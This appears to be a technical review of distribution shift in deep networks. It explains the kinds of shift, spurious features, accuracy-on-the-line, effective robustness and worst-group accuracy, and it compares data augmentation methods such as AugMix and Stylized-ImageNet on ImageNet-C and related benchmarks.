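# Data augmentation, pre-training and self-supervision as remedies for distribution shift in deep networks, and their limits

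## What is distribution shift, and how is robustness to it measured?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model is trained on and the data it is used on. A tumor detector trained on one hospital's tissue slides may do worse at a second hospital that stains its slides differently. A program that recognizes animals by day may miss them at night. Deep networks, the many-layered functions behind most current image and language software, fail in these ways even when they score almost perfectly on data similar to their training data.

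Engineers commonly try three remedies for distribution shift: altering the training examples (data augmentation), training the network on a very large general dataset first (pre-training), and letting it learn from data without human labels (self-supervision). How well any of these works depends on the kind of shift and on how robustness is measured. Researchers use at least two measures, and the same network can do well on one and badly on another.

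### What ordinary training assumes

In supervised learning each training example pairs an input $x$ with a label $y$: a photograph with the word "cat", say. The standard theory treats these pairs as random draws from one fixed probability distribution $P(X,Y)$, which gives the chance of every combination of input and label. What one wants is a network whose average error over that whole distribution is small. Nobody has the distribution, only $n$ examples from it, so ordinary training settles for the weights $\theta$ (the network's adjustable numbers) that make the average error on those examples smallest:

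$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(\theta;(x_i,y_i)\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The procedure is called empirical risk minimization (ERM).

To check a trained network, engineers hold back a random part of the data as a test set. Because the split is random, training and test examples come from the same distribution, and a high test score is good evidence about further examples from that distribution but not about examples from any other. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, call this guarantee narrow because a kitchen robot, for example, has to work in homes that nobody photographed for its training set.

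The reference distribution is the one the labeled training data come from, and reference accuracy is a model's accuracy on data from it. Data from any other distribution are out-of-distribution (OOD), and shifted accuracy is the model's accuracy on those data.

### Kinds of shift

A joint distribution factors in two ways, $P(X,Y)=P(X)\,P(Y\mid X)=P(Y)\,P(X\mid Y)$, and the textbook kinds of shift differ in which factor changes and which stays fixed. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) defines these shifts formally.

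In a *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs $P(X)$ changes while $P(Y\mid X)$ stays the same. A plant-identification app trained on summer photographs receives more pictures of seedlings and fewer of flowers in April, but a picture of a rose still shows a rose. In a *label shift*, the distribution of answers $P(Y)$ changes while $P(X\mid Y)$ stays the same. Influenza, for example, is more common in January than in June, but it causes the same cough in both months. In a *concept shift*, $P(Y\mid X)$ itself changes, so the same input calls for a different answer, as when a house with the same floor area and address sells for a different price ten years later.

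The kind of shift that matters most depends on the kind of data. According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024), shifts in computer vision are mainly changes in $P(X)$, because people label a given picture consistently, whereas shifts in tabular data are mainly changes in $P(Y\mid X)$, because the tables leave out variables that affect $Y$. The house-price table, for instance, may have no column for interest rates.

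Shifts can also be classified by where the data come from. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) treats a dataset as a mixture of domains, each with its own distribution $P_d$ and share $q_d$, so that $P=\sum_d q_d P_d$. Other writers use *environment* to mean much the same thing as domain, a set of circumstances, such as a hospital, a camera or a year, that produces its own data distribution. Under *subpopulation shift*, every domain in the test data also occurs in training and only the shares change, as when a speech recognizer trained mostly on young adults is used in a care home. *Domain generalization* is the harder task of doing well in domains that were absent from training. Real cases often combine the two. For example, a satellite-image classifier may face both new years and a new balance of continents.

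Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, distinguish in-support from out-of-support shifts, the distinction that matters most for the remedies. A shift is *in-support* if every shifted input could reasonably have come from the reference distribution and only the frequencies differ. For example, a pet classifier faces an in-support shift if it receives more indoor photographs than before but no new combination of animal and room. A shift is *out-of-support* if it includes inputs unlike any in the training data, as when a network trained only on daytime pictures is used at night. The boundary is not sharp in practice, since some sketches look nearly photographic. To divide real test sets, Cohen-Wang and colleagues train a second classifier to tell reference images from shifted ones, and use it to estimate how likely each shifted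 image would have been in the reference data.

### Cats indoors, dogs outdoors

An example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues shows how an in-support shift can ruin a classifier's accuracy. The task is to tell cats from dogs, and in the reference distribution 90% of the cats appear indoors and 90% of the dogs outdoors. A classifier that ignores the animal and labels every indoor picture "cat" and every outdoor picture "dog" is therefore right 90% of the time, and a test set drawn at random from the same distribution would give about the same accuracy. If the correlation is reversed, so that 90% of the cats are outdoors and 90% of the dogs indoors, the classifier's accuracy falls to 10%, well below the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

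The second set of pictures contains the same four groups as the first (cats indoors, cats outdoors, dogs indoors, dogs outdoors) but in different proportions, which makes this a subpopulation shift. Whether it is also a covariate shift depends on what the classifier uses as $X$. If $X$ is the whole photograph, it is a covariate shift, because a photograph of a cat on a lawn is labelled "cat" in both sets. If $X$ is only the setting, it is not, because the probability of "cat" given "indoors" falls from 0.9 to 0.1, which is a change in $P(Y\mid X)$.

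A *spurious feature* predicts the label in the training data but stops doing so under some shift. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) formalizes this by dividing the input into a core part $x^c$, whose distribution given the label is the same in training and in use, and a spurious part $x^s$, whose distribution given the label changes. A feature is therefore spurious only relative to a particular shift. For example, a sofa would be a good clue that an image shows a cat if cats always stayed indoors.

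Training can pick up such a feature even when the animal itself is in the picture. Suppose the photographs are blurry, so that the animal's outline identifies it correctly 85% of the time, indoors or out, while the setting does so 90% of the time. If the errors of the two clues are independent for each kind of animal, the most accurate rule on the reference distribution follows the setting whenever the clues conflict, and so ignores the outline. ERM minimizes only average error on the training data, so it does not favor the outline. After the reversal, a rule based on the outline would still be 85% accurate.

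Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) gave this behavior its current name in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They sort the rules a network might learn by the data on which each one fails. Some rules fail even on the training data. Others fit the training data but fail on new examples from the same source, which is ordinary overfitting. A *shortcut* works on both and fails only on OOD data, where the intended rule would have held. In their demonstration, a small fully connected network is trained on pictures in which stars always appear at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learns the positions, and its accuracy falls to chance when they vary freely. Position and shape fit the training pictures equally well, so nothing in the pictures marked shape as the intended rule. Geirhos and colleagues add that a convolutional network could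 not have learned this particular shortcut, because its design treats all positions in an image alike. Assumptions built into a system can therefore determine which rule it learns when the data fit more than one.

Geirhos and colleagues also describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for instance from a metal token that appears on the scan. Because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, the network could guess fairly well from the hospital alone.

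Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, measured this kind of failure under more controlled conditions. They used 57,868 images from camera traps at 20 sites in the American Southwest. Camera traps are fixed cameras that take a picture when an animal passes, so the background at each site hardly changes. They trained a network to identify the animals in images from ten of the sites. The network misclassified 19.06% of images taken at those ten sites on other days and 41.04% of images from nine new sites. The overall mix of species was similar in both sets, so label shift probably does not explain the difference.

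To test whether the background was to blame, Beery and colleagues cropped each picture to a box around the animal. Both error rates fell by more than half, to 8.14% at familiar sites and 19.56% at new ones, but the error at new sites was still more than double. The crops still contained some vegetation and all of the lighting, so this result doesn't rule out the background as a cause, but it suggests that simple unfamiliarity was part of the problem. Most real shifts combine causes in this way.

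The problem persists in models newer than the networks of 2018. Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo (2026) report in *WildIng* that CLIP, a model pre-trained on captioned images, reached 84.77% accuracy on African camera-trap pictures after they added a small trainable adapter and trained it on an African dataset. On an American dataset, its accuracy was 16.17%. This drop is harder to interpret than the one Beery and colleagues found, because the species may differ between the two continents, whereas the earlier experiment kept to one region so that the species would stay the same.

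### The three remedies

Data augmentation adds altered copies of training examples, such as crops, mirror images or versions with different colors, usually with the same labels. Whoever chooses the alterations decides which differences should not affect the model's answer.

In pre-training, engineers train a network on a large general dataset before fine-tuning it, which means training it further on data for the target task. They hope the features it learns from the broad data will still work on kinds of input that the task data lack.

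Self-supervised learning trains a network on tasks whose answers come from the data itself, such as filling in a hidden patch of a photograph or matching two crops of the same picture. Because this training needs no human labels, it can use far more data than people could label, and the network has no labels to predict by a shortcut.

Beery and colleagues used two of these remedies, and their network's error still doubled at new sites. They started with a network pre-trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and augmented its training images with random crops, flips and color distortions.

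Discussions of why the remedies fall short use the term *intervention*, which means a change to one part of the process that generates the data, such as setting a variable by hand. For example, a photographer who brings every dog indoors changes the setting without changing how the dogs look. Similarly, a hospital's new scanner changes the images but not the patients' lungs. Causal models define interventions exactly, but this informal definition is enough to show that an intervention on the setting would produce the reversed cats and dogs.

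### The usual test sets

Much of the evidence on image classifiers comes from networks that learn ImageNet's 1,000 everyday classes and then face a second test set with the same classes, or some of them. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, separate *natural* shifts, which rely only on unmodified images, from *synthetic* ones, for which someone has modified existing images on purpose. These test sets recur throughout the literature:

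| Test set | What it contains |
|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | New photographs from a repeat of ImageNet's own collection procedure |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions of some ImageNet classes |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Sketches of the ImageNet classes |
| ImageNet-C | ImageNet test photographs with added noise, blur, simulated weather or digital damage |
| ObjectNet | Objects in a variety of scenes, with 113 classes that overlap with ImageNet's |
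| WILDS | Ten datasets with shifts from real applications, for example between hospitals, cameras, regions or users |
| CelebA | Celebrity portraits; the usual task is hair color, with gender as the spurious feature |
| Waterbirds | Birds pasted onto backgrounds, most waterbirds over water and most landbirds over land |

Koh and colleagues included in WILDS only datasets on which shift substantially reduced accuracy, so the benchmark can't be used to estimate how often shift does harm. They list several datasets they excluded because accuracy did not fall substantially, including driving scenes from different places and Yelp reviews by different users.

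### Accuracy on the line

Older theory only loosely predicts how a network's shifted accuracy changes as its reference accuracy rises. It bounds the gap between the two by some distance between the distributions, and unless that distance is small, the bound allows almost any gap. Miller and colleagues tested the relationship empirically by training models on one distribution, testing each on that distribution and on a shifted one, and plotting the two accuracies against each other. Their experiments covered more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbor classifiers to the large convolutional networks of the day.

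The points fell close to a straight line. A linear fit accounted for 99.6% of the variation ($R^2=0.996$) among 219 ImageNet models tested on ImageNet-V2, and 98.4% for satellite images from later years. Changing the architecture, training length or number of training examples moved a model along the line and rarely off it. The line usually lies below the diagonal on which the two accuracies would be equal, so nearly every model loses accuracy under the shift, by an amount that can be predicted from its reference accuracy. Miller and colleagues named this pattern "accuracy on the line".

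The straightness depends on a change of scale. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so Miller and colleagues apply the probit function $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which stretches the range near 0 and 100%. They also offer a simple model in which the line follows from the mathematics. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, and let the inputs form a spherical Gaussian cloud in $d$ dimensions with center $y\mu$ and spread $\sigma$. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ then has accuracy $\Phi\big(\theta^{\top}\mu/(\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert)\big)$. Let the shift move the center to $y(\alpha\mu+\beta\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction, and the spread to $\gamma\sigma$. Substituting gives

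$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_2)=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_1)+\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^{\top}\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}$$

with $\mathrm{acc}_1$ for reference and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ for shifted accuracy. In many dimensions a random direction is almost at right angles to any $\theta$ that does not depend on it, so the last term shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{d}$, and what remains is a line of slope $\alpha/\gamma$.

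The derivation assumes that $\theta$ and $\Delta$ are independent, and models can depart from the line when they are not. As Miller and colleagues observe, a pre-trained model could sit above the line if its pre-training data contained information about the direction of the shift. An adversary who knows the models and picks $\Delta$ to hurt them can make the linear relationship disappear. A shift that reverses a spurious feature resembles the adversary's choice, because it pushes along the direction the models rely on.

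### Effective robustness

Where the linear trend between standard and shifted accuracy holds, high shifted accuracy may show only that a network is good in general. Taori and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical models. The first scores 80% on the standard test set and 75% on the shifted one, and the second scores 90% and 76%. The second is one point more accurate on the shifted data, but it loses 14 points to the shift, while the first loses five. Which model is more robust depends on whether robustness means higher shifted accuracy or a smaller drop.

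Their answer is to compare each model with what one would expect of ordinary models that have the same reference accuracy. Let $\beta(x)$ now stand for that expectation, which they read off a line fitted to models without any special robustness treatment. The *effective robustness* of a model $f$ is

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

Suppose ordinary models with 80% reference accuracy reach 70% under the shift, and those with 90% reach 82%. Then the first model has an effective robustness of $+5$ points and the second has $-6$. An ordinary model scores about zero, however accurate it is.

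A remedy with a positive $\rho$ is not necessarily useful, because it can raise $\rho$ while lowering accuracy on both the original and the shifted test sets. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, $\tau(f')=\mathrm{acc}_2(f')-\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$, the change in shifted accuracy when a remedy turns model $f$ into $f'$. A useful remedy should make both $\rho$ and $\tau$ positive, but few did so on natural shifts in their comparison of 204 ImageNet models.

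Effective robustness is a reliable measure only when the baseline fits well. On ImageNet-V2, ordinary models fall so close to the line that a gain of one or two points is meaningful. On wildlife photographs from new cameras, Miller and colleagues found an $R^2$ of only 0.536 for networks trained from scratch, so a network could land a few points above the line by chance. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore study only shifts with a strong linear fit, which is sensible but excludes the shifts where the linear relation does not hold.

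### Worst-group accuracy, and where the line fails

For shifts that involve a spurious feature, many researchers instead measure *worst-group accuracy*. They divide the test data into groups, typically one for each combination of label and spurious feature, and report the lowest accuracy among them. The classifier that distinguishes only indoors from outdoors has an average accuracy of 90% but a worst-group accuracy of zero, since it gets every outdoor cat and every indoor dog wrong.

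Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built Waterbirds to study such cases. Only 56 of its 4,795 training pictures show waterbirds on land. A standard network trained with ERM had a test accuracy of 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. On CelebA, where blond men make up 1,387 of 162,770 training images, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. Even in the worst group, these networks classified at least 99.9% of the training pictures correctly. They fit the rare examples, apparently by memorizing them, but did not learn a rule that worked on new ones.

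Measuring robustness by group requires knowing the groups. Without them, an average score can look good even when gains on some groups offset losses on others. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), a text classifier trained with empirical risk minimization (ERM) scored 0.870 when a planted cue agreed with the label, 0.759 on text without the cue and 0.574 when the cue conflicted with the label. Pooling the three hides how much the classifier relied on the cue.

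Spurious features also affect whether we should expect the line at all. In the example of the blurry cats and dogs, a series of classifiers could rely more and more on the setting. The one that uses only the outline scores 85% both before and after the reversal, the one that uses only the setting scores 90% before and 10% after, and the rest fall in between. If we plotted accuracy after the reversal against accuracy before it, these points would slope downward.

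Miller and colleagues found cases with no clear line. One is Camelyon17, a WILDS dataset for detecting tumor in patches of tissue, where the test images come from a hospital absent from training. Among models with 95% reference accuracy, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Another is Gaussian noise on small photographs, where the linear fit was poor ($R^2=0.44$). $R^2$ rose to 0.93 when they gave the noise the same covariance as the images, as their theoretical model predicts.

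Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, even found lines that slope downward. They took ten networks for Camelyon17 that differed only in their random starting points, and retrained the last layer of each many times. Among the versions of a single network, those that did best at the familiar hospitals often did not do best at the new one. The pattern was faint with ERM and obvious with a training method that pushes copies of the classifier to rely on different features. It disappeared when they kept only runs of one length and put all ten networks on one plot, which may be why earlier studies missed it. The same trade-off appeared on Waterbirds and on a set of research papers from successive years. Where it exists, the common practice of choosing the model with the highest reference accuracy will miss the most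 robust one.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, suggest that a spurious feature alone is often not enough to make shifted accuracy fall as reference accuracy rises. They trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region correlates with the label. With clean labels, reference and shifted accuracy still rose together. When they corrupted labels with probability 0.5 and let the networks fit every wrong label, the relation turned negative. When training stopped short of a perfect fit, it stayed positive, though weaker. In their linear simulation with noisy labels, adding data raised reference accuracy and lowered shifted accuracy. A corruption probability of 0.5 is high, so the satellite result is better evidence that the relation can turn negative than that it usually does.

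Average accuracy on a shifted test set can also hide subsets on which models with higher reference accuracy tend to do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard OOD test sets for such subsets. For chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation across models between reference and shifted accuracy was 0.86 over all 71,433 images but −0.60 over a subset of 55,000. In the camera-trap data, they found a subset of 1,000 images with a correlation of −0.77. Many of these images showed half-hidden animals or came from infrared cameras.

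To check that their search had not simply produced the negative correlations it was looking for, Salaudeen and colleagues picked the images with one set of models and measured the correlation on others. Random subsets of the same size kept the positive trend, and subsets of the images that models most often get wrong gave correlations near zero. The selected subsets vary a good deal in size; in a collection of photographs, paintings and sketches, they made up about 6% of the test images. Salaudeen and colleagues write in the conference version that the positive correlation "can be" an artifact of averaging. An earlier draft had "is often", but the softer wording fits the spread of their results better.

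There are two possible explanations for accuracy on the line, the pattern in which better models are nearly always better under shift as well. Spurious features may seldom do much harm in practice, or the popular test sets may contain few shifts that make relying on them harmful. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues for the second explanation. It derives conditions under which a shift would expose reliance on spurious features, shows that the pattern disappears when those conditions hold, and finds that most of the leading OOD datasets still display it. A network could therefore score well on those datasets while relying on spurious features. The paper recommends building tests around natural interventions, which are changes in circumstances that nobody designed, such as a pandemic.

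## What does general-purpose data augmentation repair, and where does it stop?

Data augmentation is usually the easiest of the three remedies to apply, because it needs no images or labels beyond those in the training set. In general-purpose augmentation, engineers choose one set of alterations and hope it will help against shifts they cannot foresee. Designing alterations to counter a known spurious feature is a different task. Experiments over the past eight years have fairly consistently found that general-purpose augmentation helps against surface changes to an image that resemble the chosen alterations, but much less reliably against other shifts.

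### How altered copies lead to invariance

Let $t$ be an alteration, such as a mirror flip or a small rotation, and let $p_a$ be the distribution from which the training program draws alterations at random. Augmented training averages the ERM loss over alterations as well as examples:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim p_a}\Big[\ell\big(\theta;(t(x_i),y_i)\big)\Big]$$

Augmentation changes the picture but keeps the label $y_i$, so a network that recognizes a cat but not its mirror image has a higher loss than one that recognizes both. Minimizing the loss therefore pushes the network towards *invariance*, giving the same answer for $t(x)$ as for $x$. Augmentation also widens the training distribution to include some inputs that would otherwise be out-of-support, such as tilted cats.

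The method assumes that the alteration doesn't change the label. This holds for a mirrored photo of a cat, but a mirrored "b" becomes a "d". The formula rewards invariance only to alterations that $p_a$ can produce, so a network that has learned to ignore noise may not ignore fog.

### How ImageNet-C scores a network

Most experiments on general-purpose augmentation report results on ImageNet-C, which was introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). Hendrycks and Dietterich built it by applying 15 corruptions, such as fog and JPEG compression, to each ImageNet validation photograph at five severities. Their protocol allows training with other alterations but discourages training on these 15, since the benchmark is meant to measure how well a network performs on corruptions it was not trained on.

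Some corruptions are harder than others. Fog, for instance, often hides an object more than a change of brightness does. To put them on one scale, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. If $E_{s,c}$ is the error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c=100\cdot\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

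If AlexNet misclassifies 80% of foggy pictures on average and a newer network misclassifies 60%, the newer network's corruption error for fog is 75. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average over the 15 corruptions. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100 by definition. ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network that became the usual test model in this research, scored 76.7 with ordinary training, which means its error rate averaged 76.7% of AlexNet's across the corruptions.

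A network may have a lower mCE, or a higher accuracy under shift, only because it is better in general. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also report a relative mCE, subtracting each network's error on clean images before dividing. By that measure the ResNets were no more robust than AlexNet, although their mCE was much lower.

### AugMix

Earlier work had found that networks tend to memorize whichever distortion they train on. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, tried to prevent this with variety. Applying many operations in a row produces variety, but it soon makes a picture unrecognizable, so they blend several short sequences instead. For each training picture $x$, the procedure is as follows:

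1. Make three copies of the picture and put each through its own chain of one to three operations. The program picks the operations at random from a menu that includes rotation, translation and posterizing (reducing the number of color levels), and it also picks their strengths at random.
2. Blend the three results, pixel by pixel, with random weights $w_1,w_2,w_3$ that add up to 1.
3. Blend the outcome with the original, using a random number $m$ between 0 and 1: $x_{\text{augmix}}=m\,x+(1-m)\sum_j w_j\,\text{chain}_j(x)$.
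4. Repeat the first three steps to get a second, different version.
5. Give the network the original and both versions, and compute the loss.

The loss has two parts. Let $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the class probabilities that the network assigns to the original and to the two altered versions, and let $M$ be their average. The loss is

$$\ell(p_0,y)+\lambda\cdot\frac{1}{3}\Big(\mathrm{KL}[p_0\Vert M]+\mathrm{KL}[p_1\Vert M]+\mathrm{KL}[p_2\Vert M]\Big)$$

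where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second part. The bracketed sum divided by three is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero only when all three predictions agree. The label enters the loss only through the original picture. The altered versions teach the network to be consistent, and the original teaches it to be right.

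To keep the test fair, Hendrycks and colleagues excluded every augmentation that overlapped with the corruptions in ImageNet-C, including noise, blur, and changes in contrast and brightness.

AugMix also reports what each ingredient contributes on CIFAR-10-C, a set of small photographs in ten classes with the same 15 corruptions. An ordinary network misclassified 26.9% of them. Random chains alone reduced the error to 17.0%, and adding the consistency loss reduced it to 14.7%. Chains with blending gave 13.1% without the consistency loss and 11.2% with it, which is the full method. Variety therefore accounts for most of the gain. Combining AugMix with Mixup, a method that blends two different training pictures, raised the error to 13.3%, so more mixing was not always better.

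### Noise and paintings

An older idea is to add random noise to the training images. Earlier attempts had mixed results, but Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, found that it works well if properly tuned. They draw a noise value for each pixel from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, tune $\sigma$, and leave half the images in every batch clean to keep accuracy on clean images high. On ImageNet-C, this method beat almost every earlier one for ResNet-50.

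They then replaced the fixed noise with noise from a second small network, the generator, which learns to produce whatever noise confuses the classifier most:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_\phi\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p_\phi}\big[\ell(\theta;(x+\delta,y))\big],\qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_2=\epsilon$$

$\phi$ stands for the generator's weights, and $\epsilon$ fixes the total amount of noise, since the generator could otherwise make the image unrecognizable. Half of each batch is again clean, 30% carries the generator's current noise, and 20% carries noise from earlier stages so that the classifier stays robust to it. Rusak and colleagues call the method Adversarial Noise Training (ANT). It worked better than training with plain noise, on the blur, weather and digital corruptions as well as the noise ones.

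A third approach came from a study of whether networks recognize objects by shape or texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) asked people and networks to name the object in images whose shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time and ResNet-50 chose it 22.1% of the time.

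Networks can use texture as a shortcut for classifying ImageNet photographs. Geirhos and colleagues tested a network that used only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which are too small to show the outline of most objects. The correct class was among its top five predictions for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs. Because small patches are enough to reach this accuracy, training on ImageNet does little to make a network learn shapes.

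To remove the shortcut, they repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. In the resulting dataset, Stylized-ImageNet, a cat keeps its outline but its surface might have the brushstrokes of any painting, so texture no longer predicts the class. The patch network's top-five accuracy on this dataset was 10.0%. A ResNet-50 trained on it classified 81% of the conflicting pictures by shape rather than texture.

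The table compares the methods on ImageNet-C with ResNet-50. The first four rows are from Hendrycks and colleagues, and the last is from Geirhos and colleagues. The baselines differ between the two papers, so only the change within a row is informative.

| Training | mCE without the method | mCE with it | Error on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 80.6 | 68.4 | 23.9% → 22.4% |
| Noise in random patches | 80.6 | 74.3 | 23.9% → 24.5% |
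| Stylized-ImageNet with ImageNet | 80.6 | 73.3 | 23.9% → 27.2% |
| AugMix and Stylized-ImageNet | 80.6 | 64.9 | 23.9% → 25.2% |
| Stylized-ImageNet with ImageNet | 76.7 | 69.3 | 23.9% → 25.4% |

Only AugMix also improved accuracy on clean images. In experiments by Geirhos and colleagues, further training on ordinary ImageNet reduced the clean error to 23.3% but brought the mean corruption error (mCE) back up from 69.3 to 73.8.

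Their explanation is that noise and weather disturb texture more than shape, so a network that relies on shape should be more robust. But in their own results, the network trained only on stylized pictures, which had the 81% preference for shape, had an mCE of 77.3, slightly worse than the ordinarily trained network. It also misclassified 39.8% of clean photographs, so corruption raised its error by less than it raised the ordinary network's, but from a much higher starting point. A preference for shape may therefore make a network's accuracy more stable under corruption without making it higher.

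### Training on one noise, testing on another

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, tested whether training on one distortion helps with others. They trained a separate ResNet-50 from scratch on each of several distortions, using ImageNet pictures sorted into 16 broad classes, and tested every network on every distortion. Each network beat human observers by a wide margin on the distortion it was trained on, but that training sometimes helped slightly and sometimes did harm on the others.

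In the starkest case, a network trained on either uniform noise or salt-and-pepper noise scored close to chance on the other, though the two look much alike to people. Uniform noise adds a random amount to each pixel, and salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white.

Training on a broader mixture did not solve the problem. Geirhos and colleagues trained two more networks on eight kinds of picture each, leaving out uniform noise for one and salt-and-pepper noise for the other. Each network classified all eight kinds well, but accuracy on the omitted noise was only 11 to 14%. Chance is about 6%, and a network trained on the omitted noise exceeded 70%.

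These results seem to contradict the success of noise training on ImageNet-C. Rusak and colleagues note that the earlier experiment used far stronger noise than theirs. If that explains the difference, networks learn something general from mild noise but learn to undo one particular kind of damage from heavy noise. Alternatively, their training noise may resemble many of the corruptions in ImageNet-C.

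### Gains depend on resemblance

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) examined that second possibility in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*. Researchers usually keep the test corruptions out of training, as the AugMix experiments did, but Mintun and colleagues doubted that this was enough. In a small experiment, they trained networks with various alterations other than blur and tested them on motion blur. Geometric alterations helped a great deal, but color alterations did not. This is because several shifted copies of a picture laid over one another look like a blurred picture.

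AugMix also lays shifted copies over one another. Its second-largest improvement among the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C was on motion blur, from 84 to 66.

To measure resemblance in general, Mintun and colleagues describe each alteration $t$ by its average effect on the last hidden layer of an ordinary network $\hat f$, that is, by $f(t)=\mathbb{E}_x[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)]$. They then draw a large sample $\mathbb{A}$ of alterations from the training menu $p_a$ and find the one closest to the average effect of the corruption $p_c$:

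$$d(p_a,p_c)=\min_{a\in\mathbb{A}}\Big\lVert f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c\sim p_c}[f(c)]\Big\rVert$$

They use the closest alteration instead of the average one because a network needs very few relevant examples. When they trained on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise (random bright and dark pixels), the error on impulse noise stayed low until that noise made up almost none of the mixture. A broad set of alterations can therefore protect against many corruptions at once, even if each alteration appears rarely.

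Mintun and colleagues computed this distance for all 512 combinations of nine basic augmentations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, combinations closer to the corruption gave lower error, with a rank correlation above 0.6. Brightness was an exception.

If resemblance explains the gains, they should shrink on corruptions that don't resemble those in ImageNet-C. Mintun and colleagues wrote 30 new corruptions, including warps, sparkles and checkerboards, and kept the ten least similar to the old ones. They fixed this selection before looking at any augmentation method's results. They also set the severities so that a model with ordinary training would do about equally well on both sets, and an ordinary ResNet-50 had an average error of 58.1% on the old set and 57.7% on the new one. The table shows how far each method lowered those errors, in percentage points calculated from their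 results. AutoAugment applies a set of image transformations tuned for accuracy on clean pictures, Patch Gaussian adds noise to a square of the picture, and DeepAugment passes the picture through an image-processing network whose weights have been deliberately altered.

| Method | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on the dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 5.7 | 1.9 |
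| Patch Gaussian | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| ANT | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Every gain shrank on the new corruptions. Patch Gaussian and AugMix did equally well on ImageNet-C, but AugMix kept more than half of its gain on the new set and Patch Gaussian kept about an eighth. The figures for ANT and DeepAugment are less comparable because those methods came with their own training settings. Robust networks that didn't rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent decline from ImageNet-C to the new set, so the new corruptions probably weren't simply harder.

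Some of the remaining gains also came almost entirely from two of the new corruptions, blue noise and checkerboard. Without them, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have had errors of 57.3% and 57.2%, compared with 57.4% for ordinary training. AugMix's error would still have been about three points lower than with ordinary training.

Mintun and colleagues recommend splitting corruptions the way one splits examples, training on some and testing on others that are dissimilar. ImageNet-C has only 15 types of corruption, so a researcher who tunes a set of augmentations on it can easily overfit to those 15. Still, the broader sets of augmentations did transfer in part, which suggests that a network can learn something beyond the exact distortions it has seen.

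### From corruptions to natural shifts

Synthetic shifts, such as fog and noise added by a program, are at best a substitute for the shifts that occur in practice. Two papers from 2020 seemed to reach opposite conclusions about whether gains on synthetic shifts carry over to natural ones.

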